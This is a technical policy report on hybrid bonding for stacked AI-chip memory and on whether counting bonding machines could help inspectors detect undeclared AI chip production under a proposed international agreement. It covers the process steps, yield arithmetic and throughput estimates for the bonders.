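# Hybrid bonding tools and the verification of AI chip production

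## Stacked chips and the case for monitoring how they are made

Hybrid bonding joins two pieces of silicon circuitry directly, copper to copper, without solder. Chipmakers already use it for some processors and image sensors. The makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI processors depend on, expect to adopt it in later generations. Researchers who draft international agreements on AI want inspectors to be able to tell whether a country is making AI chips that it has not reported. Monitoring hybrid bonding machines could help with that if most of the memory for AI chips one day has to pass through them.

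### Inside an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models. Buyers see it as one chip, but it is a package that holds several dies, which are pieces of circuitry cut from a silicon wafer. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the model's numbers and feed them to the logic. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), leading accelerators rely on chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), a packaging method from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that places logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Many designers now also split the logic into chiplets, which are dies meant to be joined into one larger chip.

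The memory has to be this close because processor speed has long grown faster than memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data. A fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) traces the name for this problem, the "memory wall", to a 1994 paper by William Wulf and Sally McKee. Ordinary DRAM, the working memory of computers, sits on separate chips and connects to the processor through fairly narrow channels on the motherboard. HBM stacks DRAM dies and places the stack next to the processor, where many more channels can run in parallel. Every major maker of AI chips uses HBM, including Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of the component cost of the main US accelerators between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic dies stayed near 13 or 14 percent.

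To build a stack, the manufacturer first runs vertical wires through each memory die by etching, deposition, filling and polishing (Pau and Bachiraju, 2024). Tiny bumps of solder, called microbumps, then connect each die to the one below. In thermocompression bonding, a main method for HBM today, a machine presses the dies together and heats them until the solder joins the contacts on both sides. A base die at the bottom handles traffic between the stack and the processor. Engineers describe a stack by its number of memory dies, so a 16-high stack has sixteen on top of the base die.

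Hybrid bonding joins dies without bumps. Their insulating surfaces touch directly, and copper pads set into those surfaces bond to each other, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Metrology Under Pressure* explains. This makes the stack shorter and lets the connections sit closer together. According to AI Frontiers, it also improves performance and lowers power use. The surfaces must be extremely clean and flat, since height differences of a few nanometers can ruin a bond. In March 2024, Pau and Bachiraju wrote that its use in stacked DRAM "may still be a ways off". *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race* (Yu, 2026) reported that by July 2026 SK hynix, the leading HBM maker, was preparing hybrid bonding for next-generation memory.

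### Why an agreement would need to detect undeclared production

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training any AI model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Inspectors can check such a ban only if they know where the chips are. The draft agreement therefore requires every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. (The H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022, is the standard unit of computing power in this literature.) Making covered chips without reporting them, known as undeclared production, would defeat the arrangement, because the chips could go straight to a site that nobody monitors.

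A violator would not need many unmonitored chips to reach the prohibited level. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years, on efficiency assumptions they describe as optimistic, and that 1,000 H100s would take about twelve days at the same efficiency. A violator could hide a thousand chips among the millions in the world, so Scher and colleagues care about the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total.

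A cluster of that size is hard to find once it is running. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews the available detection methods by facility size. Satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, largely because of their cooling plant. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, hidden clusters across a wide range of sizes would be dangerous under the draft's own limits and invisible from above.

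Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, judges that tracking new chip production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold and distributed. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip enters the monitoring system as it leaves the production line, inspectors have to search for hidden stock only once, when the agreement starts.

### The argument from concentration

Koopmanschap and Barten think production monitoring is feasible because so few firms are involved in turning bare silicon into finished accelerators. TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced logic and dominates CoWoS packaging. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Inspectors at a small number of sites could follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to the data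 center that installs it. Governments would refuse most transfers to places outside the system and stop production at any plant that inspectors could not track. If all else failed, they could halt all new production, which is also practical because there are so few plants.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the controls on chip factories to be the first of these measures to weaken. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model needs less computing power, so a smaller and simpler factory can supply its chips. At some point a covert factory becomes realistic, although they add that hidden data centers would by then be an even harder problem. They also say, in one sentence that names no particular machine, that tracking chip-manufacturing equipment alongside the chips would strengthen the controls.

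Koopmanschap and Barten's case relies heavily on market share, which is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Frontiers puts the three big memory makers at 97 percent of HBM wafer production. Inspectors can use that figure to see where nearly all HBM comes from, but a government planning undeclared production would turn to the other 3 percent or build its own supply. China has already begun to build one. AI Frontiers guessed in February 2026, with much uncertainty, that Chinese firms could make enough HBM that year for about 600,000 H100-class accelerators. By December the Chinese memory maker CXMT was producing limited amounts of HBM3E, the generation used in many current accelerators, with yields of 20 to 30 percent against roughly 70 percent at SK hynix, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026). The claim that only three firms produce HBM is therefore no longer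 true, although those three still make most of it. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is where an independent count of machines would be most useful.

### What Article VI would monitor

Scher and colleagues turn the same idea into obligations in Article VI of their draft. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring of chip plants and key inputs, and would track each new AI chip until it is installed in a declared facility. The article covers fabrication of HBM and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. Where monitoring is not feasible, production would stop until the technical body accepts the arrangements. The coalition's Executive Council could also cap annual output so that no country builds up the capacity for a quick breakout.

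The draft has stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips. Sales of AI chips between member states carry a presumption of approval, whereas equipment transfers need the consensus of the Executive Council. The stated reason is that a chip works for a few years, while a factory can go on producing for many more. The stricter rule is meant to guard against a country that joins, builds up a supply chain under the agreement's protection and then withdraws.

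Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants and weigh, or in some cases x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. The comparison is limited because an HBM stack, unlike a missile, would fit in a pocket. Scher and colleagues concede that chips are harder to monitor, because it is difficult to tell what a chip does from its outside, and they leave the monitoring methods to a future annex. Their notes suggest starting with HBM production, logic dies, packaging and later steps, and inputs such as EUV machines.

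Neither the article nor its notes mention hybrid bonders, and no other published proposal for an AI agreement appears to single them out. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals, of which six would track chip production, three would inspect chip plants and two would place export controls on manufacturing equipment. Bonding machines have no separate entry. Proposals that name a machine usually give EUV as the example, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) does. Some measures could cover bonders without naming them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes custody records for components along the whole supply chain, and continuous monitoring of plants with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits.

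### Denying a machine and watching one

Hybrid bonders come up in the debate on export controls. AI Frontiers notes that the US controls of December 2024 left out hybrid bonding equipment, and recommends that Washington consider restricting it. The aim would be to keep the machines out of China, and people writing about chips usually use "chokepoint" in that sense.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, defines which equipment is a "key chokepoint." Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), equipment qualifies if no country of concern, a group that includes China, makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's product. The bill's Senate sponsors want to stop adversaries from buying tools they cannot build themselves, according to the Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Ricketts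 Introduce MATCH Act* (2026).

A verification chokepoint is a production step that inspectors can watch to learn about all the output that must pass through it. The machine that performs this step may already be in the country and running legally. Inspectors want to know how much it makes and for whom.

Export controls and monitoring can fail under different conditions. If export controls force a Chinese memory maker to fall back on an older kind of HBM, the controls have worked, because the resulting accelerators are worse. But inspectors who watch only the newer machines would miss that production, and a government that wants undeclared chips badly enough may settle for worse ones. Conversely, a Chinese bonder as good as any foreign one would end the policy of denial, but inspectors could still count such machines if the agreement required their maker to give them its records.

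The two policies can also conflict. *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that China's largest chip equipment makers were buying their way into the field in October 2026. Analysts cited in the article linked the push to US controls, because China can't get the tools for smaller transistors and denser stacking is one of the few ways left to make faster chips. Denial thus gives China a reason to create additional suppliers, which would make an inspector's count harder.

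### Five tests for a verification chokepoint

A production step is useful to inspectors to the extent that it meets five conditions.

- Chipmakers cannot avoid the step. This has to hold even for a maker who would accept lower performance. HBM itself does fairly well, given that every major accelerator maker uses it. A particular way of joining the dies does less well for as long as another way still yields usable memory.

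- Few firms supply the tools. Sales and service records from a handful of companies give inspectors a starting count that does not depend on the word of the country under inspection. A supplier inside that country is worth less for this purpose, unless inspectors can check its records independently.

- Inspectors can count the tools, and the count limits output. If a manufacturer places dies one at a time, a 16-high stack takes sixteen bonds, so *N* machines that each make *r* bonds an hour can finish at most *N* × *r* / 16 stacks an hour. Declared output far below that ceiling would call for an explanation.

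- Inspectors can tell covered use from other uses. Steps differ enormously here. Four US designers of AI chips took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025 but only about 12 percent of advanced logic, by the estimate of Epoch AI. An inspector on a CoWoS line sees mostly accelerators, and one beside an EUV machine sees a great many chips for phones and PCs. Hybrid bonding has a mixed clientele: TechSearch International (2025) lists image sensors, flash memory and processors for desktops, gaming and servers among its applications, with HBM as a future one.

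- The other four conditions last. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to stay concentrated in the coming years, while Barnett warns that tracking would become substantially harder if it spread out. Scher and colleagues have in mind a halt that could run for decades, far longer than anyone can forecast the market for a machine.

Inspectors could start with the bonding machines that HBM makers already own. Would hybrid bonders meet these tests better than those machines? If so, when will enough of the world's HBM be bonded on them to change what inspectors can learn?

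## How hybrid bonding works, step by step

The bonding machine does only one step of hybrid bonding. Before two pieces of silicon reach it, other machines set copper pads into their surfaces, polish those surfaces almost perfectly flat, treat them with plasma and wash them. Afterwards, a furnace finishes the joint. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Hybrid Bonding Better*, the polishing affects how many bonds succeed more than anything else does. An inspector on such a line would see a lot of equipment besides the bonders.

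Hybrid bonding is simplest when a manufacturer joins two whole wafers face to face. Memory makers mostly want to stack single dies, which adds several complications.

### Setting copper pads in an insulator

Both wafers arrive with their transistors and wiring finished. A deposition machine covers each one with an insulating film, usually silicon dioxide or silicon carbonitride (SiCN). The film then needs a first round of heating to drive out gas left over from the deposition. Pleschke and Dragoi (2026), in *Hybrid & Fusion Bonding*, warn that without this step the gas escapes during the final heating and forms bubbles between the wafers. (Both work at EV Group, an Austrian maker of wafer bonders.)

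Next, an etching machine cuts holes in the film where the pads will go. Other tools line the holes with a barrier metal, which stops copper from spreading into the insulator, and then with a thin seed layer of copper. A plating bath fills the rest of each hole with copper. Chip factories use the same kinds of machine to make ordinary wiring, so none of the steps so far are specific to hybrid bonding.

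### Polishing with the copper slightly low

Plating leaves surplus copper across the wafer. The manufacturer removes it by chemical-mechanical planarization (CMP), which polishes the wafer with a rotating pad and a chemical slurry until the insulator reappears. For hybrid bonding, the polished surface has to meet two requirements.

The insulator must be extremely smooth. Pleschke and Dragoi put the limit on its average roughness at 0.5 nanometers (nm), about the width of two copper atoms. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) gives a stricter figure of about 0.2 nm. Manufacturers can make films this smooth. *Critical Challenges with Copper Hybrid Bonding for Chip-to-Wafer Memory Stacking* (Zhou, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers at the memory maker Micron measured between 0.12 and 0.21 nm on three kinds of insulating film.

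The copper must end up slightly lower than the insulator around it. CMP removes the two materials at different rates, which leaves a shallow bowl in each pad. Hybrid bonding needs a small, controlled amount of this effect, called dishing, although it is a nuisance in ordinary chipmaking. Pleschke and Dragoi put the right depth at 3 to 5 nm, and slides from NCCAVS (2023), a Californian chapter of the American Vacuum Society, give an acceptable range of 1 to 5 nm.

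If the bowl is too deep, the two copper pads don't touch and the connection stays open. If it is too shallow, the copper expands during heating and pushes the insulating surfaces apart. Copper that stands above the insulator is worse, because the wafers may separate before they reach the furnace, according to 3D InCites' *IME*, which covers studies at Singapore's Institute of Microelectronics. Polishing can also remove too much insulator and expose the barrier metal around a pad, which prevents bonding there.

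These requirements must hold from the center to the edge of a 300-millimeter wafer, with a permitted variation of only a few nanometers. Engineers check this with an atomic force microscope, which scans the surface with a very fine tip. TechSearch International notes that Samsung did so after polishing when it built a 16-high HBM stack with hybrid bonding.

### Why the recess is a few nanometers

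Copper expands more than the surrounding insulator when it gets hot, and this difference closes the gap between the pads. A rough estimate needs only the depth of the pad, the rise in temperature and the difference in expansion, which is about 16.5 parts per million per degree Celsius. For a pad 1 micrometer (µm) deep that the furnace heats from 25 to 300 °C:

1 µm × 275 °C × 16.5 × 10⁻⁶ per °C ≈ 4.5 nm

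Each pad rises by about 4.5 nm, so two facing pads can close a gap of about 9 nm. If polishing left a much wider gap, the pads would not touch.

Pleschke and Dragoi use a rule of thumb, based on measurements, that each micrometer of copper expands by about 1 nm for every 50 °C. It gives 5.5 nm for the same pad, which is close enough to suggest that the simple calculation is about right. By that calculation, the pad would rise by 2.9 nm in a furnace at 200 °C and by 6.2 nm at 400 °C. A manufacturer who has to keep the chips cooler must therefore polish to a shallower recess, with less room for error.

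This simplified estimate treats the copper as free to expand straight up. In a real pad, the insulator confines the copper on all sides, which pushes more of it upward, but the copper also sticks to the walls of its hole and softens as it heats. Engineers settle the final numbers by experiment. The NCCAVS slides suggest measuring the recess on each batch and adjusting the furnace temperature to match.

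### Cleaning and plasma activation

After polishing, a machine washes off slurry and debris with high-frequency sound waves in liquid (megasonic cleaning). The wafers then go into a plasma chamber, where ionized gas makes the insulator chemically reactive. Chip Scale Review (2024) describes then spraying the memory dies and the wafer beneath them with purified water, which covers their surfaces with oxygen-hydrogen groups. These groups hold the surfaces together when they meet.

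Plasma activation lets the insulators form a strong bond at about 400 °C or less. Without it, they would need more than 1,000 °C, which would destroy any finished chip.

But the effect wears off. Moisture from the air weakens the bond and corrodes the copper, and even a thin layer of copper oxide can stop two pads from fusing (Arjunamahanthi, Kottur and colleagues, 2025, *The Future of Electronics Packaging Is Chiplet Architecture*). Zhou and colleagues tested how long a manufacturer can wait before bonding. They treated three insulating films with three gas mixtures, left them for up to 32 hours and measured how far a drop of water spread on each, since water spreads flat on a well-activated surface. A mixture of argon and oxygen worked best. All three films stayed fully activated for at least two hours, and SiCN remained good enough for about twelve.

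### Alignment and contact at room temperature

The wafers then go into the bonder. Its microscopes locate alignment marks near opposite edges of the two wafers, often using infrared light, which passes through silicon, and precision stages move the wafers until the marks line up. The permitted error is 50 to 200 nm, depending on the size of the pads. A larger error leaves pads unconnected or connects them to the wrong ones, causing open circuits or shorts.

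The bonder can correct a shift or a rotation fairly easily. A wafer that earlier processing has stretched is harder to correct, because pads that match at the center will miss each other near the edge. Pleschke and Dragoi describe measuring many points across each bonded pair and feeding the errors back into the process, since one correction for the whole wafer is not enough below about 100 nm.

To start the bond, a pin gently presses the wafers together at one point, usually the center. The surfaces stick there at room temperature, and the contact spreads outward by itself in a wave that pushes the air out. If the surfaces touch in two places at once, they can trap a pocket of air, which becomes a void. A wave that travels too fast can distort the wafers and spoil the alignment.

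A single speck of dust can leave a void much wider than itself, because it props the stiff surfaces apart. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which the voids were about twenty times as wide as the particles. At that ratio, a 1 µm particle leaves a 20 µm void, wide enough to cover several connections in a memory stack with pads 10 µm apart.

### Heating and inspection

The bonded wafers go into a furnace for an hour or two. In the insulator, weak hydrogen bonds turn into strong covalent ones. The copper pads swell until they meet, and then copper crystals grow across the boundary. Zhou and colleagues could not find the original boundary in electron microscope images of a finished joint.

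Arjunamahanthi and colleagues give a temperature of 200 to 300 °C, while Pleschke and Dragoi give 300 to 400 °C. The lower range matters more for HBM because the stack and the materials that support it during assembly tolerate less heat. One way to lower the bonding temperature is to plate the pads with nanotwinned copper, whose crystals are oriented so that atoms move across the joint more easily. It bonds at about 200 °C, although Semiconductor Engineering reports that it needs more reliability studies. In *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, Chiang (2026) names heat and polishing as threats to the memory makers' schedule.

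Finally, an acoustic microscope sends sound through the bonded silicon to look for voids, which appear as white specks in a dark image. The manufacturer usually cannot undo a bad bond found at this stage.

### Joining whole wafers or single dies

In wafer-to-wafer bonding, the manufacturer joins two complete wafers and then cuts them into dies. Makers of image sensors and flash memory have years of experience with this method. In die-to-wafer bonding, the manufacturer cuts one wafer first, picks out the working dies and places them one at a time on another wafer. Results presented at a conference in May 2026 set records for both methods in bond pitch, the distance between the centers of neighboring connections.

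| | Wafer-to-wafer | Die-to-wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Finest pitch at the 2026 conference | 200 nm (imec and EV Group) | 1 µm (CEA-Leti) |
| Time to bond | Seconds for a pair of wafers | Hours to fill one wafer with memory stacks |
| Die sizes | Must be identical | Can differ |
| Use of tested dies | Good and bad dies go in together | Only dies that passed a test go in |

Imec (2026), a Belgian research center, kept the pads on every die of a 300-millimeter wafer within 40 nm of their targets. CEA-Leti (2026), a French research institute, tested chains of up to 100,000 die-to-wafer connections. The chains performed as expected at pitches from 5 µm down to 2 µm, but yield fell at 1 µm because existing bonders could not place dies accurately enough.

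Neither record matters much for HBM. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*, connections in HBM4 are about 10 µm apart, a distance that die-to-wafer bonding already handles comfortably. An engineer at the equipment maker Lam Research told the magazine that memory makers want hybrid bonding mainly because it makes the stack thinner. They need a method that produces enough good stacks at an acceptable cost.

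Wafer-to-wafer bonding is much faster than die-to-wafer bonding. A single wafer-to-wafer bond joins hundreds of dies at once, whereas a die-to-wafer bonder attaches dies one after another, at up to about 2,000 an hour on current machines.

### Why memory makers prefer single dies

HBM makers mostly pursue die-to-wafer bonding because too many of their memory dies are faulty. TrendForce (2026) relayed an April estimate that less than 60 percent of Samsung's DRAM dies for HBM4 were good, and put the usual threshold for mature production at about 80 percent. Suppose a manufacturer stacks sixteen whole wafers on which 80 percent of the dies work. If the faults fall at random, the chance that all sixteen dies in a column are good is 0.8¹⁶, or less than 3 percent. If only 60 percent work, it is about 3 in 10,000. For 80 percent of the columns to work, nearly 99 percent of the dies on each wafer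 would have to be good. Real faults tend to cluster, which improves the odds somewhat.

Zhou and colleagues reached the same conclusion for Micron in 2023, calling wafer-to-wafer bonding uneconomic for stacks of eight or sixteen dies. The base die would also have to be exactly the same size as the memory dies, as TechPowerUp reported in 2024. This would be awkward now that large customers want base dies made to their own designs.

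Choosing single dies creates its own problems. Sawing a wafer apart makes dust. When Zhou and colleagues cut wafers with a laser, the number of particles rose sevenfold and hardly any dies remained clean enough to bond. They got much better results by cutting a shallow groove with the laser, washing away the debris and etching through the rest with plasma. Thin dies also bend, so one edge may touch down before the other and trap air.

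Engineers cannot simply reuse a polishing process that worked elsewhere. Chip Scale Review (2023) describes an existing process that left a visible gap between the copper pads when it was used for die-to-wafer bonding.

Stacking also takes hours instead of seconds, so Zhou and colleagues needed to know how long activation lasts. During those hours the bottom wafer, which may be only 50 µm thick, rests on a temporary carrier. Manufacturers usually attach it with an organic glue that can't withstand 200 °C. Zhou and colleagues tried two glues that their suppliers rated above 300 °C, but both formed voids or detached at 350 °C. In a 180 °C process, the copper joined well, but the insulator formed a porous layer along which copper spread, which could let current leak between connections.

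They replaced the glue with a thin inorganic film that can withstand 350 °C. Using this film, they made sound joints between a memory die and the base wafer. They left the electrical and reliability tests for a later publication, so the paper shows that the joint can work but gives little evidence of how a tall stack would perform over years of use.

A manufacturer has to test its dies to select the good ones, but a test probe scratches the pads and sheds particles onto a surface that must be spotless for bonding. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC tests its dies partway through the process and then polishes them again before bonding. Any manufacturer that does the same needs an extra pass through the polishing tools.

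### Is wafer-to-wafer bonding a live option for HBM?

Arjunamahanthi and colleagues list HBM stacks among the applications of wafer-to-wafer bonding, and TechPowerUp's 2024 report treated the method as a requirement of hybrid bonding. Micron's argument deserves more weight because Micron makes HBM and knows its own yields. Wafer-to-wafer bonding looks unrealistic for a whole stack of sixteen or twenty dies until memory yields improve enormously.

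Bonding whole wafers together is more plausible when the dies are joined only in pairs. Some companies are exploring a design in which two memory dies are bonded face to face without bumps, and microbumps then join the pairs into a stack. A 16-high stack would have eight hybrid bonds and eight layers of microbumps, including the layer above the base die. If a manufacturer made the pairs from whole wafers with 80 percent good dies, 64 percent of the pairs would contain two good dies. The manufacturer would waste a fifth of its good dies by bonding them to bad ones, which is expensive but not absurd, and the waste would shrink as yields improved.

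Pleschke and Dragoi describe a further compromise, collective die-to-wafer bonding. The manufacturer places tested dies on a temporary carrier, then bonds the whole carrier to a wafer in one step. The manufacturer can still choose good dies, and activated surfaces wait less time before bonding, but errors from the two placements add up. The method still needs a machine that handles dies one at a time, as well as a wafer bonder.

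An inspector would have to know which method a plant uses, because the limit on output from placing dies one by one does not apply to a machine that joins hundreds of them in a few seconds.

### How small losses add up in a tall stack

Even with perfect dies, a stack can fail at any bond. If each bond succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the stack, a stack with *n* bonds survives with probability *pⁿ*. A 20-high stack survives 82 percent of the time at 99 percent per bond, about 90 percent at 99.5 percent per bond, and 98 percent at 99.9 percent per bond. A 16-high stack survives 85 percent of the time at 99 percent per bond.

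The formula assumes that failures are independent. In practice, a badly polished wafer would spoil many stacks at once, while spare connections might save a few. Still, the formula shows why a 99 percent success rate per bond, which would be excellent for a single joint, is poor for HBM. At that rate, bonding failures alone would ruin almost a fifth of 20-high stacks, along with the twenty tested memory dies in each.

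At a conference in September 2026, a senior director at SK hynix's American subsidiary said a yield of 90 to 98 percent and a lifetime of three to five years were non-negotiable before the company adopts hybrid bonding, according to the Korean business daily 헤럴드경제 미주판's *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (2026). If the director meant the yield of finished 20-high stacks, each bond would have to succeed 99.5 to 99.9 percent of the time, even if nothing else went wrong.

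Current products, which use microbumps, do not reach that range. Samsung's HBM4 yield rose from below 60 percent in February 2026 to 80 percent in August, according to a Korean newspaper report relayed in TrendForce's *Samsung’s HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026). SK hynix had passed 70 percent by November, according to Korean press reports cited by 杨 (2026) in *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%*. SK hynix has not published a number, but it told investors in October that HBM4 yields had beaten its original plan. For HBM4E, the next generation, Samsung's chief technology officer cited more than 70 percent in reliability tests, according to Financial News' *Samsung pushes HBM lead as HBM4E yield tops 70%* (2026).

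These figures are the best available, but they are hard to compare. "Yield" can mean the share of memory dies on a wafer that are good, the share of finished stacks that work, or the share that pass a later test, and press reports rarely specify which. One report gives Samsung's "below 60 percent" as the yield for HBM4, while another gives it as the yield for the DRAM dies inside HBM4. There appears to be no published production yield for hybrid-bonded HBM.

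### How the line differs from a microbump line

A plant that uses microbumps first makes the bumps by depositing and plating metal, then strips the masking material and checks their shape with optical tools, as SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes. Samsung and Micron then put a film between the dies to fill the gaps while heat and pressure join the solder. SK hynix stacks all the dies, melts the solder in one pass through an oven and fills the gaps with a liquid compound called underfill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). In both cases the filler helps hold the dies together, so a stray particle does much less harm than in a hybrid bond.

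Hybrid bonding uses no solder or underfill, so the line needs no oven to melt solder or equipment to inject underfill. It needs CMP machines, plasma chambers and megasonic washers close to the bonders, because the surfaces must be bonded soon after they are prepared. It also needs a furnace for the final heating and, for single dies, a way to cut wafers without contaminating them with dust. Some of these tools may share a housing with the bonder. For example, Kinex, from Applied Materials and the Dutch firm Besi, combines surface preparation, bonding and measurement in one system.

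The air has to be cleaner as well. TechSearch International gives class 100 as the minimum, which under the older American standard means at most 100 particles of half a micrometer or larger per cubic foot. Semiconductor Engineering calls for Class 3 or better in die-to-wafer bonding. This probably refers to the current international scale, whose Class 3 is about a hundred times cleaner than class 100. Bonders often enclose the dies in small sealed compartments to help reach such levels.

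Polishing and plasma tools are a more distinctive sign of hybrid bonding when they sit next to the bonders in a very clean room with no solder oven or underfill. The tools alone would not identify a hybrid bonding line, since HBM makers also polish wafers when they build the vertical wires through each die. A plant that made hybrid-bonded pairs and joined them with microbumps would have equipment for both hybrid bonding and soldering.

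## The bonding machines and how many a memory line needs

Die-to-wafer bonders place dies one at a time, so their speed limits how many stacks a plant can make. An inspector who knows that speed can estimate output from the number of machines. The estimate is rough, mainly because bonders in production seem to run far below their specified speed.

### One placement, step by step

Besi leads the market for these machines and gives the specifications of its hybrid bonder in *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC*. A loading module at the front feeds in a 300-millimeter target wafer. The dies arrive separately, stuck to a film on a frame or to a carrier wafer of silicon or glass. The machine frees a die from the film by pushing it up with a needle or a multi-stage ejector.

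A flipper then turns the die over, and a moving bond head carries it to its place on the wafer. Cameras locate the alignment marks, and the bond head corrects its position and lowers the die onto the wafer. While the wafer is still inside, the machine can use infrared light to check how accurately the die was placed. At Besi's rated speed of 2,000 placements an hour, the cycle takes 1.8 seconds on average.

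All this movement happens close to a surface that has to stay free of particles. *Hybrid Bonding Process Flow* (Patel, Xie and Koch, 2024) names the bond head and the flipper as sources of particles inside the machine. Besi keeps the air in the working area at ISO Class 3 for this reason.

The same machine can bond both thin memory dies and large processors. It accepts dies from half a millimeter square to 33 by 28 millimeters, and from 25 to 800 micrometers thick. It changes its own tools, and the factory's computer can switch it between products automatically. A plant would still have to develop the polishing and cleaning for each product, but an inspector could not conclude from a bonder's model that it makes only logic chips.

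### Surface preparation and bonding in one system

Manufacturers can run the Chameo on its own or connect it to the machines that prepare the surfaces. Kinex, the joint system from Besi and Applied Materials, connects them. Applied Materials' *Hybrid Bonding at Scale* (2025), a market brief by the analyst firm Futurum, lists Kinex's modules: wet cleaning, plasma activation, degassing (which drives out trapped gas and moisture), infrared measurement, the bonder and a buffer for holding material.

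The main reason to combine them is that surfaces must be bonded within a limited time after activation. A marketing director at Applied Materials explains in *Why the World Needs an Integrated Chiplet-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonder* that a single system can control how long each surface waits between the two steps. Wafers also travel between steps in an enclosed space, away from dust. Futurum reports that Kinex takes about ten minutes to check the alignment of bonded dies and correct the process, which used to take one to two hours.

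A Kinex system can hold one or two bonders for research, two to four for early production, or up to six for high-volume production. Two plants with the same number of systems could therefore differ severalfold in output, so an inspector should count the bonders inside each system. Besi's *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q4-25 and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) reports that one leading logic customer had installed six integrated lines with 30 bonders in total, an average of five per line.

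The sealed design could also make hybrid bonding harder to recognize from outside the room. Raaijmakers (2025), in *With Kinex, Applied and Besi provide a glimpse into their hybrid bonding technology*, notes that the system could eventually work in ordinary packaging plants, which are less clean than chip factories. If so, an exceptionally clean room would no longer be a reliable sign of a hybrid bonding line.

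### Accuracy, price and delivery time

Besi specifies an accuracy of 100 nm at three sigma, meaning about 99.7 percent of placements should fall within that distance of the target. It measures this with glass test pieces, which are easier to bond well than thin dies that bend. According to the transcript of Besi's February 2026 earnings call, chief executive Richard Blickman told analysts that 100 nm was enough for the logic and memory products then planned. By then the company had finished a prototype with 50 nm accuracy for customers to test.

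Korean press reports give different prices for hybrid bonders. According to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Builds Hybrid Bonding Mass Production Line* (2026), the trade publication The Elec put Besi's hybrid bonder at about 6 billion won ($4.3 million), roughly twice the price of competing machines. A year earlier, the chairman of Hanmi Semiconductor said that hybrid bonders cost more than 10 billion won each, according to TrendForce. Hanmi sells thermocompression bonders, and its chairman was arguing that memory makers did not need anything else yet. The lower figure is probably more reliable because it is newer and comes from reporting on an actual negotiation. Either price is small for a government that wants its own supply of AI chips.

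Blickman said that many of Besi's more advanced machines, including the Chameos, take 12 to 16 weeks to build. He was discussing several product lines, including machines that place dies with solder, so the hybrid version may take longer. Even so, a plant could add bonders within half a year of ordering them, and the new machines would not show up in an annual count for months.

Besi's specifications do not include the machine's dimensions, weight or power draw, so it is hard to judge how easily someone could conceal a bonder in an ordinary building, or whether its electricity use would reveal it.

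### Wafer-to-wafer machines

Patel and colleagues describe wafer-to-wafer bonders that align two wafers in one chamber, then press them together under vacuum in a second. A wafer-to-wafer bonder has no flipper or fast-moving bond head. It aligns each pair of wafers only once, so it can spend longer on the alignment. EV Group specifies an alignment accuracy better than 50 nm for its GEMINI FB system, which makes it twice as accurate as Besi's current die-to-wafer bonder.

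The contact wave crosses a wafer in seconds, but Patel and colleagues estimate that the first bond takes around 20 minutes to form in the chamber. At that pace, one chamber would join three pairs of wafers an hour. If each wafer carried 500 dies, that would be 1,500 joined dies an hour, close to the rated speed of a die-to-wafer bonder. An anonymous industry expert in In Practise's *Besi & Hybrid Bonding’s Path to Scale* (2025) used a much shorter time, one minute per pair, as a simple example. EV Group also builds its systems from modules and adapts them to each customer. To estimate capacity from a count of wafer-to-wafer machines, an inspector would therefore need to know how many chambers the machines have and how long each bond takes.

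### Yearly output of one bonder

For die-to-wafer bonding, the calculation is simple:

good stacks per year = placements per hour × 8,760 × share of time in use × share of good stacks ÷ dies per stack

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The share of time in use allows for maintenance, calibration, loading and waiting for material. Suppose a bonder runs at 2,000 placements an hour for 70 percent of the year, and 60 percent of its 20-high stacks work:

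2,000 × 8,760 × 0.7 × 0.6 ÷ 20 ≈ 370,000 stacks

Tom's Hardware gives a lower rate of around 1,600 placements an hour for Kinex, citing Applied Materials and Besi. With the machine in use half the time:

1,600 × 8,760 × 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 20 ≈ 210,000 stacks

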